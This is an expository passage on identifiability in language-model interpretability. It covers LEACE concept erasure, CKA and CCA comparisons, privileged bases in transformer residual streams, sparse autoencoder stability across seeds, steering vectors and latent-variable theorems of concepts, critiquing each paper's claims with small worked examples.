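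*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for a projection P to prevent this. Let s be the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the concept, which is (1, 1) here if formal counts as 1 and informal as −1. The projection prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept if and only if Ps = 0. This condition requires no metric, and it determines which direction P must send to zero but not where P sends other vectors.

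An orthogonal projection that removes (1, 1) satisfies the condition and sends the text at (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). If we do the same in an equivalent model, where M turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), and convert the result back, we get (0.6, −0.4). The claim that the concept was removed holds in both models, but what remains of the text is different.

The LEACE method uses a different projection. For embeddings with mean zero, a single concept and an invertible covariance Σ, it is

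P = I − s sᵀΣ⁻¹ / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

In the example, P subtracts the second coordinate from both coordinates, which sends (2, 1) to (1, 0). It moves the four texts an average squared distance of 2, compared with 2.5 for the orthogonal projection. In an equivalent model, s becomes Ms and Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, so P becomes MPM⁻¹. Erasing the concept and then applying M therefore gives the same result as applying M and then erasing the concept.

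The projection LEACE uses is the best one under every metric, even though LEACE is defined as minimising a squared Euclidean distance. To remove the concept from a reading w · x of the vectors, we have to subtract something whose covariance with the concept equals the reading's. The weighted sum of coordinates that does this with the smallest variance is a multiple of the best linear prediction of the concept, and this is what LEACE subtracts. Since LEACE changes every reading as little as possible, it also minimises the total change, however a metric weights the readings.

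The method depends on the texts used to estimate s and Σ, and it prevents only linear detection. It can also erase the original vectors entirely. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole vector of properties as the concept and gives an example where the condition forces P to be zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

Other recent methods reintroduce the Euclidean metric. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) starts with its own orthogonal version of LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept with a steering vector is equivalent to LEACE if the data have mean zero and are already white, which a real model's vectors generally are not.

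### Comparing whole representations

Researchers also use single scores to compare the representations of two networks on the same inputs. Scores from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) stay the same when either network's representations are transformed by an invertible linear map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) showed that no measure with this property can meaningfully compare representations when the vectors have more dimensions than there are inputs. An invertible matrix can then convert almost any set of vectors into any other, so the measure gives almost every pair of networks the same score.

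They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. If X and Y are tables of the two networks' vectors, with a row for each input and with the column averages subtracted, its linear version is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes, rotation and uniform rescaling don't affect CKA, but other invertible linear maps can. Directions with more variance count for more in both networks.

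| Measure | Changes that never affect it | Result for the two Paris-and-Rome models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two embeddings | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 0 and 0.71 for the French and Italian texts |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts | 0.70 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shifts | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao distance between predictions | Any change that preserves the predictions | The same distances in both models |

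CKA therefore rates two models with identical predictions as only partly similar. CCA's perfect score is little evidence that the models are similar here, because almost any pair of models would get one with only three texts in two dimensions. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with language models by collecting many more texts than there are dimensions.

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, while CCA did not. Equal predictions would not guarantee such a match, so here too training seems to favour some members of an equivalence class over others.

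## Interpretability claims that depend on a basis

Researchers often say that a neuron in a language model, a feature of a sparse autoencoder, or a direction in a vector space represents a concept. Each of these claims singles out an axis in a space of vectors. Two models can make the same predictions with different axes, so these claims need other support, such as the architecture, an assumption like sparsity, or experiments on the network.

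### Sparsity and the choice of axes

Suppose four texts, about law, music, chess and cooking, have the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). Each vector has one non-zero coordinate, so it seems natural to call the first coordinate "law". A suitable rotation turns the four vectors into

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

All lengths and distances are unchanged, but no coordinate is zero, and the first coordinate no longer carries any information about the topic.

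Someone with only the rotated vectors could search for the axes that make them sparsest, and would recover the original four axes up to order and sign. Those axes are the right ones only if the sparse description is the right one. Suppose instead that the second coordinate of the rotated vectors records whether a text is in the past tense, the third whether it is formal, and the fourth whether those two answers match. Then the rotated vectors are the true description, and the search for sparsity finds the wrong axes. Sparsity is therefore an assumption that picks out axes, like the assumption of non-Gaussian sources in independent component analysis.

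### Which parts of a transformer have preferred axes

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads this vector through a matrix and adds its result back to it. One kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The coordinates between the two matrices are the neurons.

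The nonlinear function gives the neurons preferred axes. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A matrix after the ReLU therefore can't in general undo a rotation before it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that some simpler changes remain possible. We can reorder the neurons, and with ReLU we can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number.

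Even when a representation has preferred axes, many of its neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

By contrast, a transformer's architecture gives its residual stream no preferred axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that layers read from the stream and write to it only through matrices, so we can rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate. They allow any invertible transformation, but transformers also rescale the stream according to its size, and only rotations and reflections preserve that size. *Residual Streams*, a personal blog post, contrasts this with image models that apply ReLU just before they add to the stream, which gives their stream preferred axes.

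Some coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers are up to 20 times larger than the rest. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 of these outliers in a typical layer. If the model's features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of each vector would look like draws from a bell curve. The actual coordinates had much heavier tails, which disappeared when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same vectors.

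Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. They replaced the usual normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, with one that does not, and the outliers remained. Next, they rotated the resulting model's stream and adjusted all the model's matrices, which hardly changed its loss of about 3.02. Finally, they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. These models learned just as well without outliers in their streams, so transformers don't need outliers.

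This left Adam, a popular training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales its adjustment to each weight separately, so its steps depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training a model with 12 million parameters twice on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis of the coordinates rose from 0, the value for a bell curve, to above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, whose steps don't depend on the axes, it stayed near 0, although training took about 16 times as many steps. They call this conclusive, but they tested only one very small model.

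The rotation argument is only that the rotated model computes the same function, and the model that Elhage and colleagues rotated did so almost exactly. The outliers are therefore compatible with the argument, although a forum post, *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, interprets them as a sign that it fails for trained models.

### Learned features and random seeds

A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector h as

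h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b,

where d₁ to dₙ are learned directions, b is a fixed vector, and all but a few of the weights z are zero. There are usually many more directions than h has coordinates. A ReLU autoencoder learns to keep most weights at zero because training penalises large ones, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest.

A linear map can change how many of an embedding's coordinates are non-zero, but it preserves weighted sums. An embedding that is a weighted sum of a few feature directions can therefore still be written that way after the map, with the same weights and transformed directions. So if the tokens are varied enough, an exact and unique sparse description of a model's final embeddings would carry over to every model with the same predictions. Real autoencoders leave some error, though, and their training minimises its Euclidean length, so they may learn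 different features after a linear map has stretched the space.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem about when the description is unique. The theorem requires that every vector be an exact weighted sum of at most k directions, and that no vector have two such descriptions. For example, if k is 2 and d₃ = d₁ + d₂, the second requirement fails because the vector d₃ can be described either as d₃ alone or as d₁ + d₂. If both requirements hold and the data include a suitable set of vectors, any two sets of directions that fit the data are equal up to permutation and scaling.

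For 16,384 directions with 20 active at a time, the theorem requires about 10¹³³ vectors. Much less data can be enough in practice. In an artificial test with 16 hidden directions, three active at a time, the theorem would require 940,800 vectors, but TopK autoencoders trained on 50,000 recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. With real language models the reconstruction is never exact, so only experiments can show whether different runs agree.

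Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to make the average cosine as high as possible, once using the directions that detect the features and once using the directions d that rebuild the vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same criterion.

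Only 42 percent of the features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30 percent in the much larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear explanations, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses some features that people could have interpreted, which makes it harder to list all of a model's features in order to check, for instance, that it will never lie.

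Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Matched features in their TopK autoencoders, also trained on Pythia-160M, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The average rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Matched features with similar directions also had similar meanings, according to a language model that compared their explanations.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with half as many features as Paulo and Belrose, who had found that smaller autoencoders agree more. They also compared only the directions d and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Finally, they reported an average cosine instead of the share of features above a threshold, and the average can be 0.80 even if many features have no counterpart.

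The studies disagree about which autoencoders are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU, while Song and colleagues found the most agreement with TopK and a closely related type. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the vectors less accurately than TopK autoencoders with similar sparsity. Greater agreement may therefore require accepting less accurate reconstruction.

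Their main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds. On average, a feature had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 percent in almost none. The unstable features fired less often, mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and mattered little for reconstruction or next-token prediction. More training reduced the instability, but about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

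Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different choices of axes within the same space. To show how this can happen, they generated vectors from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. As in the case where d₃ = d₁ + d₂, vectors in a plane can be written as sums of a few directions in many ways.

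In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs do span similar spaces. But these spaces have an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole, so the features are far less confined than they would be in a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues concede that the artificial example doesn't prove that all unstable features arise this way. In a more decisive control experiment, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability disappeared, but automatically generated explanations of the features could still score highly, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a feature is reproducible.

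Good reconstruction is not evidence that two sparse autoencoders have learned the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but in one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B only 2 percent of the features strictly matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. They also prove that the features converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes the disputed claim that all the best solutions share one set of features.

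*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends presenting autoencoder features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting their stability across seeds. Even perfect stability would not show that another model with the same predictions has the same features, because all these experiments hold the language model fixed and vary only the autoencoder. They can show that a method describes one model's vectors reproducibly.

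### Steering vectors and the missing baseline

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even within one network, a steering vector's effects don't determine the vector. Adding αv to an internal vector h changes the token scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of h. If the null space of J contains a nonzero vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for every number c. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same approximate effect as v.

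The argument is valid, but it requires a non-zero v₀ that has no effect on any text, and J usually varies from text to text. For the final embedding, the diversity condition rules out such a vector, because only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with every pivot difference.

Venkatesh and Kurapath worked at the middle layers, where the null space could be larger. They estimated its size from the network's vectors on 200 prompts, which varied noticeably along only 57 to 139 directions out of several thousand. But they used one vector per prompt, and 200 vectors can't span more than 200 dimensions. Adding a vector along a direction in which the network's vectors don't vary could also have a large effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check whether these directions belong to the null space of J.

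They ran the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend, and took v to be the average difference between the network's vectors for the two prompts in each pair. They then added to v a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and used classifiers to compare the trait in the resulting outputs.

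They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They also compared v with a vector from a different method, the first principal component of the same data. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their effects on the trait differed by at most 0.25.

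These small differences are hard to interpret without an unsteered baseline. If v hardly changed the trait, then v and v plus a random vector would give similar scores whether or not J had a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably steer the models, but they give no numbers in the text or tables comparing the trait with and without steering, and a steering strength of zero appears only as a point on their plots. The random vector may also have been too short to matter, because their formula doesn't scale v to length 1, and adding a unit vector to a much longer v barely changes its direction.

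The sentiment pair in Llama, which has a cosine of −0.54, shows why the baseline matters. A principal component has no preferred sign, so the same method could have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. In the linear approximation, flipping a vector reverses its effect. If the two vectors steer equally with one choice of sign, they steer in opposite directions with the other, unless neither steers at all.

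Venkatesh and Kurapath do report a baseline for the token scores, and it counts against their explanation. In Qwen, steering moved the scores by distances of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding a random vector as long as v moved them a further 85 to 105 percent of that distance. In Llama the figure was 54 to 84 percent. Vectors in the null space would hardly have moved the scores. Because replacing v with a random vector also removes the effect of v, it should change the scores even more than adding one, and this is the result they stress.

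Another test found differences of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes these to noisier classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which should make Cohen's d smaller.

A vector's effect on one trait doesn't determine the vector, which is a weaker claim than theirs but clearly true. In the first Paris-and-Rome model, adding v changes the logarithm of the ratio of "Paris" to "Rome" by v · (2, −2). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1) are at right angles, but both raise it by 2. Relative to "the", (1, 0) makes "Paris" more likely, while (0, −1) makes "Rome" less likely. A test that compares only the two cities would miss this difference. Such side effects are common, since Mueller and colleagues found that steering a single autoencoder feature often changed several concepts at once. "The direction for formality" is therefore ambiguous unless we say what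 else must stay the same.

### One network and its equivalence class

An axis that the predictions don't determine may still be used in one network's computation. Suppose two small networks compute the absolute value of a number a. Network A adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Network B has one neuron and a skip connection from the input to the output, and computes 2 × ReLU(a) − a. Both networks output 3 for inputs of 3 and −3.

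Network A has a neuron that is active only when a is negative. If we switch it off, the network turns −3 into 0 but still gives the right answer for positive numbers. So "this neuron detects negative numbers" is a true claim about how network A works, even though network B has the same outputs and no such neuron. But it would be false to say that every network with these outputs has a neuron for negative numbers.

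Identifiability theorems describe what all networks with the same outputs share, so they give no reason to doubt a well-tested claim about one network. Interventions can test such a claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether the feature affects only that concept.

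Some facts about a network explain little about how it works. Training produces outlier coordinates in the residual stream, for example, but they are a feature of how the network stores its vectors. If we rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match, the outliers disappear, while every neuron has the same value as before on every text, up to rounding, and the network computes everything in the same steps. A claim that a neuron reads from a certain direction in the stream is more robust, because the direction rotates with the stream.

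Someone who wants to monitor one particular model may need only claims about that model. To apply a finding to another model with the same predictions, they need either an invariant or the matrix that relates the two models' embeddings. Researchers may also want to claim that a training method usually produces certain axes, even though the predictions don't require them. To test that, they have to train the language model itself several times, as Nelson and colleagues did with Pythia. They compared the ICA axes of two copies and found only partial agreement.

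## What latent-variable theorems call a concept

A model's predictions do not determine the axes of its embedding space, so the claim that one direction represents gender needs other support. A theory of how the text was produced could provide it. Suppose that hidden variables such as gender, tense and topic helped produce the text. A concept is then one of these variables, and a direction represents the concept if values along it vary with the variable. The claim that a direction represents a concept in this sense is a claim of structural identifiability.

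Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer such a theorem for next-token predictors. They write the probability of a text x followed by a token y as

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where c is a list of discrete hidden variables, such as (feminine, plural), and the sum runs over all the joint values c₁, c₂ and so on that the list can take. The variables may influence one another in any way, and different joint values may produce the same text.

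The equation assumes that the text doesn't help predict the next token once we know c. After "The capital of Fr", the next token depends on the letters already written, so c must include spelling as well as meaning. Liu and colleagues call the hidden variables human-interpretable concepts, but the equation doesn't require them to be interpretable and would hold even if c were simply the text so far.

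Their main result is that, under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The bracket is a column of numbers that lists the log probability of each joint value given the text. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text. If the result holds, the embedding is a linear summary of what an ideal reader could infer about the hidden variables.

### Where the matrix comes from

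Assume that the model's predictions match the true distribution. For any joint value c, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side doesn't depend on c, so we can average the right side over all joint values with any weights we like. Liu and colleagues use p(c | y), the probability of each joint value given the token alone. They then subtract the same equation for the pivot y₀. The left side becomes f(x) · g₀(y), as in the proof of the linear theorem, and the right side has three parts:

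- a weighted sum of the numbers log p(cᵢ | x), with weights p(cᵢ | y) − p(cᵢ | y₀)
- a constant that doesn't depend on the text
- a remainder, which comes from log p(c | x, y).

A model with d dimensions needs d such equations. Let L again be the matrix whose columns are the pivot differences of d chosen tokens. Let R be the matrix of weights, with a row for each chosen token and a column for each joint value. If we can ignore the remainder, multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the result, with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹R. L comes from the model, while R describes how the tokens relate to the hidden variables.

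The theorem has four conditions. The first makes L invertible, and the other three are meant to make the remainder small.

- Diversity: the pivot differences span the embedding space, as in the linear theorem.
- Near-invertibility: the text and the next token together almost determine c, so that one joint value has a probability of 1 − ε, with ε close to 0.
- Slow change: p(c | y) differs little between each chosen token and the pivot. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
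- Coverage: for every joint value, log p(c | x, y) changes by at most δ when we replace a chosen token with the pivot, and δ approaches 0.

The last two conditions also shrink the part that the theorem is about. Slow change makes the entries of R small, since they are the very differences that it limits. Coverage is more restrictive still. By Bayes' rule, the change that it limits equals

log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

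The first term is the same for every text, so if the whole expression never exceeds δ in size, the second term can vary by at most 2δ between texts. With δ = 0.1, the ratio of a chosen token's probability to the pivot's could be at most 22 percent higher after one text than after another. In a real language model, such ratios vary far more than that. These d log-ratios also determine the embedding, so in the limit the theorem describes a model whose predictions for the chosen tokens hardly depend on the text. Liu and colleagues call coverage a mild condition and concede only that slow change is hard to verify.

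The equation can still hold if each token can come from only one joint value of c. Then p(c | y) is 1 for that value and 0 for all others, so the remainder is zero and the equation is exact. In this case, the tokens differ as much as possible in what they reveal about c, which is the opposite of slow change.

French subject pronouns provide an example. "Il" is masculine singular, "elle" feminine singular, "ils" masculine plural and "elles" feminine plural. Consider a model that predicts only these four tokens, with three-dimensional unembeddings (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), in that order. After some text, the subject is feminine with probability 0.8 and, independently, plural with probability 0.1. The four pronouns then have probabilities of 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08. With "il" as the pivot, the embedding consists of three log-ratios, (1.39, −2.20, −0.81), and the matrix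 A has the rows

(−1, 1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 1).

### A matrix that need not be invertible

In the pronoun model, A has three rows and four columns, so it has no inverse. We can still recover the four probabilities from the three log-ratios, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But in general, A has one column for each joint value of the hidden variables, and the number of joint values grows very quickly with the number of variables. Twenty binary concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint values, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions. A must then map a vector of more than a million numbers to one of about four thousand, so many different vectors map to the same embedding.

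"Up to a linear transformation" is therefore a weaker claim here than in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Their matrix was invertible, so either model's embeddings determined the other's. Here, the log-probabilities of the joint values determine the embedding, but the embedding does not necessarily determine the log-probabilities.

If we also assume that the concepts are independent of one another given the text, the log-probability of a joint value is a sum of twenty terms, one for each concept. Twenty numbers then determine the whole column, so a few thousand dimensions are plenty. In the pronoun model, gender and number were independent, so the third coordinate of the embedding is the sum of the first two. But Liu and colleagues do not assume independence, and they count allowing any dependence between concepts as an advantage of their approach.

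### Gender and number, or gender and something else

The theorem uses only the joint values of the variables, so it leaves open which variables they are. For example, if we code feminine and plural as 1, and masculine and singular as 0, we can replace number with a new variable, "gender XOR number", which is 1 when exactly one of gender and number is 1.

| Pronoun | Gender | Number | Gender XOR number |
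|---|---|---|---|
| il | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| elle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ils | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| elles | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gender and the new variable determine number, so no information is lost. There are still four joint values, each with the same probability and pronoun as before, but the names (1, 0) and (1, 1) have been swapped. If we list the joint values in the same numerical order as before, "elle" and "elles" trade places. The second and fourth columns of A swap, as do the matching entries of the column of log-probabilities, so their product is the same embedding.

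The conditions of the theorem don't change either. Diversity concerns only the unembeddings, while ε, δ and the total variation distance are maxima and sums over joint values, so the order of those values doesn't affect them. The two hidden variables may now depend on each other, but the model allows any dependence. So if the theorem holds for gender and number, it also holds for gender and "gender XOR number". This argument is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions.

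Two binary variables allow three such factorings, and three allow 840, if we don't count swapping the variables or reversing their values. We could also treat the four pronouns as values of a single variable, and so as a single concept. At best, the theorem identifies a distribution over joint values, but not how many concepts there are or which distinctions they correspond to.

### Pairs of texts that differ in one concept

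Liu and colleagues apply their theorem to individual concepts by comparing pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. They conclude that as each text makes c nearly certain, the difference between the two embeddings depends only on the concept that changed. For a binary concept, every such pair would then give the same direction, which would explain why the difference between "man" and "woman" is nearly parallel to the difference between "king" and "queen". The same matrix A would explain why adding this direction changes the concept and why a linear probe can detect the concept.

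The argument has a gap. Liu and colleagues show that as c becomes nearly certain, its distribution approaches one in which the concepts are independent, as measured by KL divergence. But the embedding depends on the logarithms of small probabilities, which barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose that after each of four texts, a different pronoun has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The step from masculine to feminine is (9.15, 4.57, 4.57) in the singular and (0, −4.57, 4.57) in the plural. These steps are far from parallel, and raising 0.97 towards 1 doesn't bring them closer to parallel.

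If the texts instead make gender and number each 99 percent certain, independently of each other, the step is (9.19, 0, 9.19) in both the singular and the plural. With the recoded variables, changing gender while keeping "gender XOR number" fixed means going from "il" to "elles" or from "ils" to "elle". The first step is (9.19, 9.19, 18.38) and the second is (9.19, −9.19, 0), so the recoded variables fail this test.

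Parallel steps can therefore favour one factoring over another. They would favour the same one in every equivalent model, because invertible linear maps preserve exact parallelism. But in this example they favour one because the model's uncertainty about gender is independent of its uncertainty about number, and the theorem neither assumes nor implies that independence.

### Who supplied the labels

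Real text has no record of its hidden variables, so Liu and colleagues could compare embeddings with the true c only in simulations. They generated binary hidden variables with random links, generated observed variables from them, and trained a network to predict one observed variable from the rest. A linear classifier recovered the hidden variables from the network's representations more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, which is consistent with the near-invertibility condition. They trained and scored the classifier on the same hidden variables they had used to generate the data, so the test didn't compare different ways of factoring c.

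They tested the consequences for pairs on real language models, using the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had collected. Each concept has between 4 and 228 pairs of words, such as "actor" and "actress" for male→female. For each concept, they calculated a difference vector from the pairs and trained a linear probe to tell the two sides apart. They scaled all the vectors to length 1 and multiplied every difference vector by every probe's weights. According to the theory, the resulting table should be close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 where the difference vector and the probe belong to the same concept and near 0 elsewhere. They report this pattern in Pythia, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models.

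A probe trained on the same pairs as the difference vector would tend to agree with it anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test, computing the difference vectors from half of the pairs and training the probes on the other half, and compared the result with probes trained on shuffled labels. The alignment persisted with the held-out pairs and disappeared with the shuffled labels. They found a similar pattern for eight other contrasts, including positive and negative words. So the directions are real regularities in the models' vectors.

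The rest of the table is weaker evidence. When a concept is paired with another concept's probe, the paper predicts only a value below 1, which is true of any two vectors of length 1 unless they point in exactly the same direction. Park and colleagues had already found that most of these concepts were nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2 under their own metric.

The concepts came from the people who chose the word pairs. Someone decided that "actor" and "actress" differ in gender, and that "king" and "queen" differ in the same way. The list also includes thing→colour, with the pair "ant" and "black", and thing→part, with "bus" and "seats". It is hard to see how either pair differs in exactly one binary variable. Six of the 27 concepts are the contrasts among four verb forms, as in "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". The step from "add" to "adds" is the step from "add" to "adding" plus the step from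 "adding" to "adds", so if the same verbs appear throughout, the six directions can't all be independent. One could just as well count them as a single concept with four values.

Other word pairs would have tested other concepts. For "gender XOR number", we could pair "actor" with "actors" and "actresses" with "actress", since each pair goes from 0 to 1. If the step from singular to plural is the same for both genders, the two differences point in opposite directions and cancel, and no linear probe can separate the words with value 0 from those with value 1. The experiment could therefore provide evidence against an unsuitable factoring, but only if someone proposes that factoring to test. The names of the concepts still come from the word lists.

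Liu and colleagues used the same labels to evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained four kinds, including a new one that encourages features to vary together, on the final layer of three Pythia models. For each of the 27 concepts, they found the feature that correlated best with the supervised probe's output. In the two larger models, the average correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.77, and the new kind had the highest average in both. An autoencoder that factored the same joint values differently would score badly on this test, even if it satisfied the theorem equally well.

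Correlations for single concepts ranged much more widely, up to 0.995 for the step from pronouns to possessives ("he" to "his"). But that concept has only four pairs, or eight words, and each autoencoder has 32,768 features. The best of that many random, normally distributed features would have a correlation of about 0.97.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the theorem's conditions. They used the normalised outputs of the 27 probes in place of p(c | x), although the concepts are not mutually exclusive. Even for the texts where these outputs were most concentrated, their estimate of ε was about 0.75, while the theorem requires it to be close to 0. They multiplied |log ε| by the estimated total variation distances, got values below 0.09, and concluded that the remainder is negligible. But the product is small largely because ε is near 1, so log ε is near 0. With ε = 0.01 and the same distances,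 the largest value would be about 1.35.

### Other definitions of a concept

According to Liu and colleagues, *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats both text and concepts as continuous, which fits poorly with language. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses discrete concepts, as Liu and colleagues do, but explains linear directions by how gradient descent learns, not by identifiability. Liu and colleagues add that both theories assume an invertible relation between concepts and text, so the concepts can be fully recovered from the text.

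Marconato and colleagues posit no hidden variables and describe their stance on latent concepts as agnostic. To study gender in their framework, a researcher appends a question such as "Is the subject feminine?" and chooses which answer tokens to compare, so the researcher explicitly supplies the label. The drawback of this approach is that their theorems don't explain why linear patterns arise.

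| Work | What counts as a concept | What the theory aims to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A contrast between words that differ in one respect | How directions, probes and steering vectors are related |
| Liu and colleagues | A discrete hidden variable, linked to others in any way | Embeddings are roughly linear in the log-probabilities of joint values |
| Rajendran and colleagues | A continuous hidden variable | The space of concepts, up to a linear map |
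| Jiang and colleagues | A discrete hidden variable that the text reveals | Why training produces linear directions |
| Zheng and colleagues | A continuous hidden variable behind observations from known categories | Each variable, up to order and a separate change of scale |
| Kong and colleagues | A discrete choice made while solving a problem | Each choice and its links, up to renaming its states |
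| Marconato and colleagues | No hidden variables | Which linear patterns all equivalent models share |

These definitions aren't interchangeable, because one theory's concept may be a mixture of another's. We can't tell from the word "concept" alone which distinctions a theorem shows can be recovered.

### What could favour one factoring

A defender of the latent-variable approach can reply that "gender XOR number" is an artificial variable, and that a better theorem would exclude it. Zheng and colleagues use sparsity to do this, preferring the description with the fewest links between categories and concepts. Their theorem covers continuous variables, but the idea also works for the pronouns. Suppose that in one collection of texts 20 percent of subjects are feminine and 10 percent are plural. A second collection has the same share of plurals, but 80 percent of its subjects are feminine.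 A third differs from the first only in its share of plurals. If gender and number are independent within each collection, each change affects only one of the two variables.

After the recoding, the first change affects both variables, raising the share of feminine subjects from 20 to 80 percent and the share of subjects for which "gender XOR number" is 1 from 26 to 74 percent. The recoded factoring therefore needs three links and the ordinary one needs two, so choosing the sparser factoring gives gender and number.

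This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary factoring, but it depends on how the collections happen to differ. If they had differed in gender and "gender XOR number" one at a time, the same rule would have selected the recoded variables. Zheng and colleagues liken this reliance on varied categories to the way children learn concepts by comparing kinds of animal. In their example, comparing sharks with turtles still works when some other concepts don't vary enough to be identified. Identifying concepts that never vary between categories, such as the lighting in pictures of animals, requires a further condition.

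Interventions can provide a similar reason. If a novelist turns a hero into a heroine without adding any characters, one variable changes in the ordinary factoring and two change in the recoded one. If we had many texts from before and after such edits, and knew that each edit changed a single variable, we could rule out the recoded factoring. Ordinary training text doesn't record which differences came from a single change. Causal structure might also help, if we had reason to expect only a few links between hidden variables. Liu and colleagues allow every possible pattern of links, so they can't use causal structure to choose between factorings, although they hope later work will recover causal relations from embeddings.

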